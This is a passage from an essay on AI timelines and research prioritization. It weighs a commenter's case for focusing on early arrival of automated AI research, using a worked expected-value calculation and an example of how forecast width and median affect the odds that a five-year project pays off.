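Another commenter on the Forethought essay accepted broad timelines but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. They gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. They argued that work aimed at early arrival achieves more because fewer people are doing it, the near future is easier to plan for, and the danger is greater if AI comes soon. They added that such work stays fairly useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

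A small calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose there is a 25% chance of early arrival, and that well-aimed work is worth 1 unit if AI comes late and $k$ units if it comes early. If work aimed at one case is useless in the other, early work is worth $0.25k$ on average and late work 0.75, so early work wins if $k$ is more than 3. Now let early work keep 40% of the value of late work if AI comes late, and late work keep only 10% of the value of early work if AI comes early. Early work then wins if

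$$0.25k + 0.4 \times 0.75 > 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25k,$$

which is true whenever $k$ is more than 2. A person can therefore think early arrival is three times less likely than late arrival, and still have good reason to spend all her time on it.

Ord accepts that early work has special advantages, so he and the commenter disagree mainly about how large those advantages are compared with the gains from projects that grow for a decade. The commenter's most sympathetic counterargument was that much work should aim to make a good future better, which may be easier to influence if AI comes late. None of these points depends directly on the width of anyone's forecast.

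A forecast's width affects priorities only by changing the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off, and it often changes that chance less than the median does. With a median wait of 8 years, widening a forecast from a log standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.2 raises the chance of arrival within five years from 28% to 35%, which reduces the expected value of a five-year project by about a tenth. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 was about as wide as Ord's in relative terms, but its median was 2030. A five-year project begun then had a more than 50% chance of coming too late on Kokotajlo's forecast, compared with 20% on Ord's.
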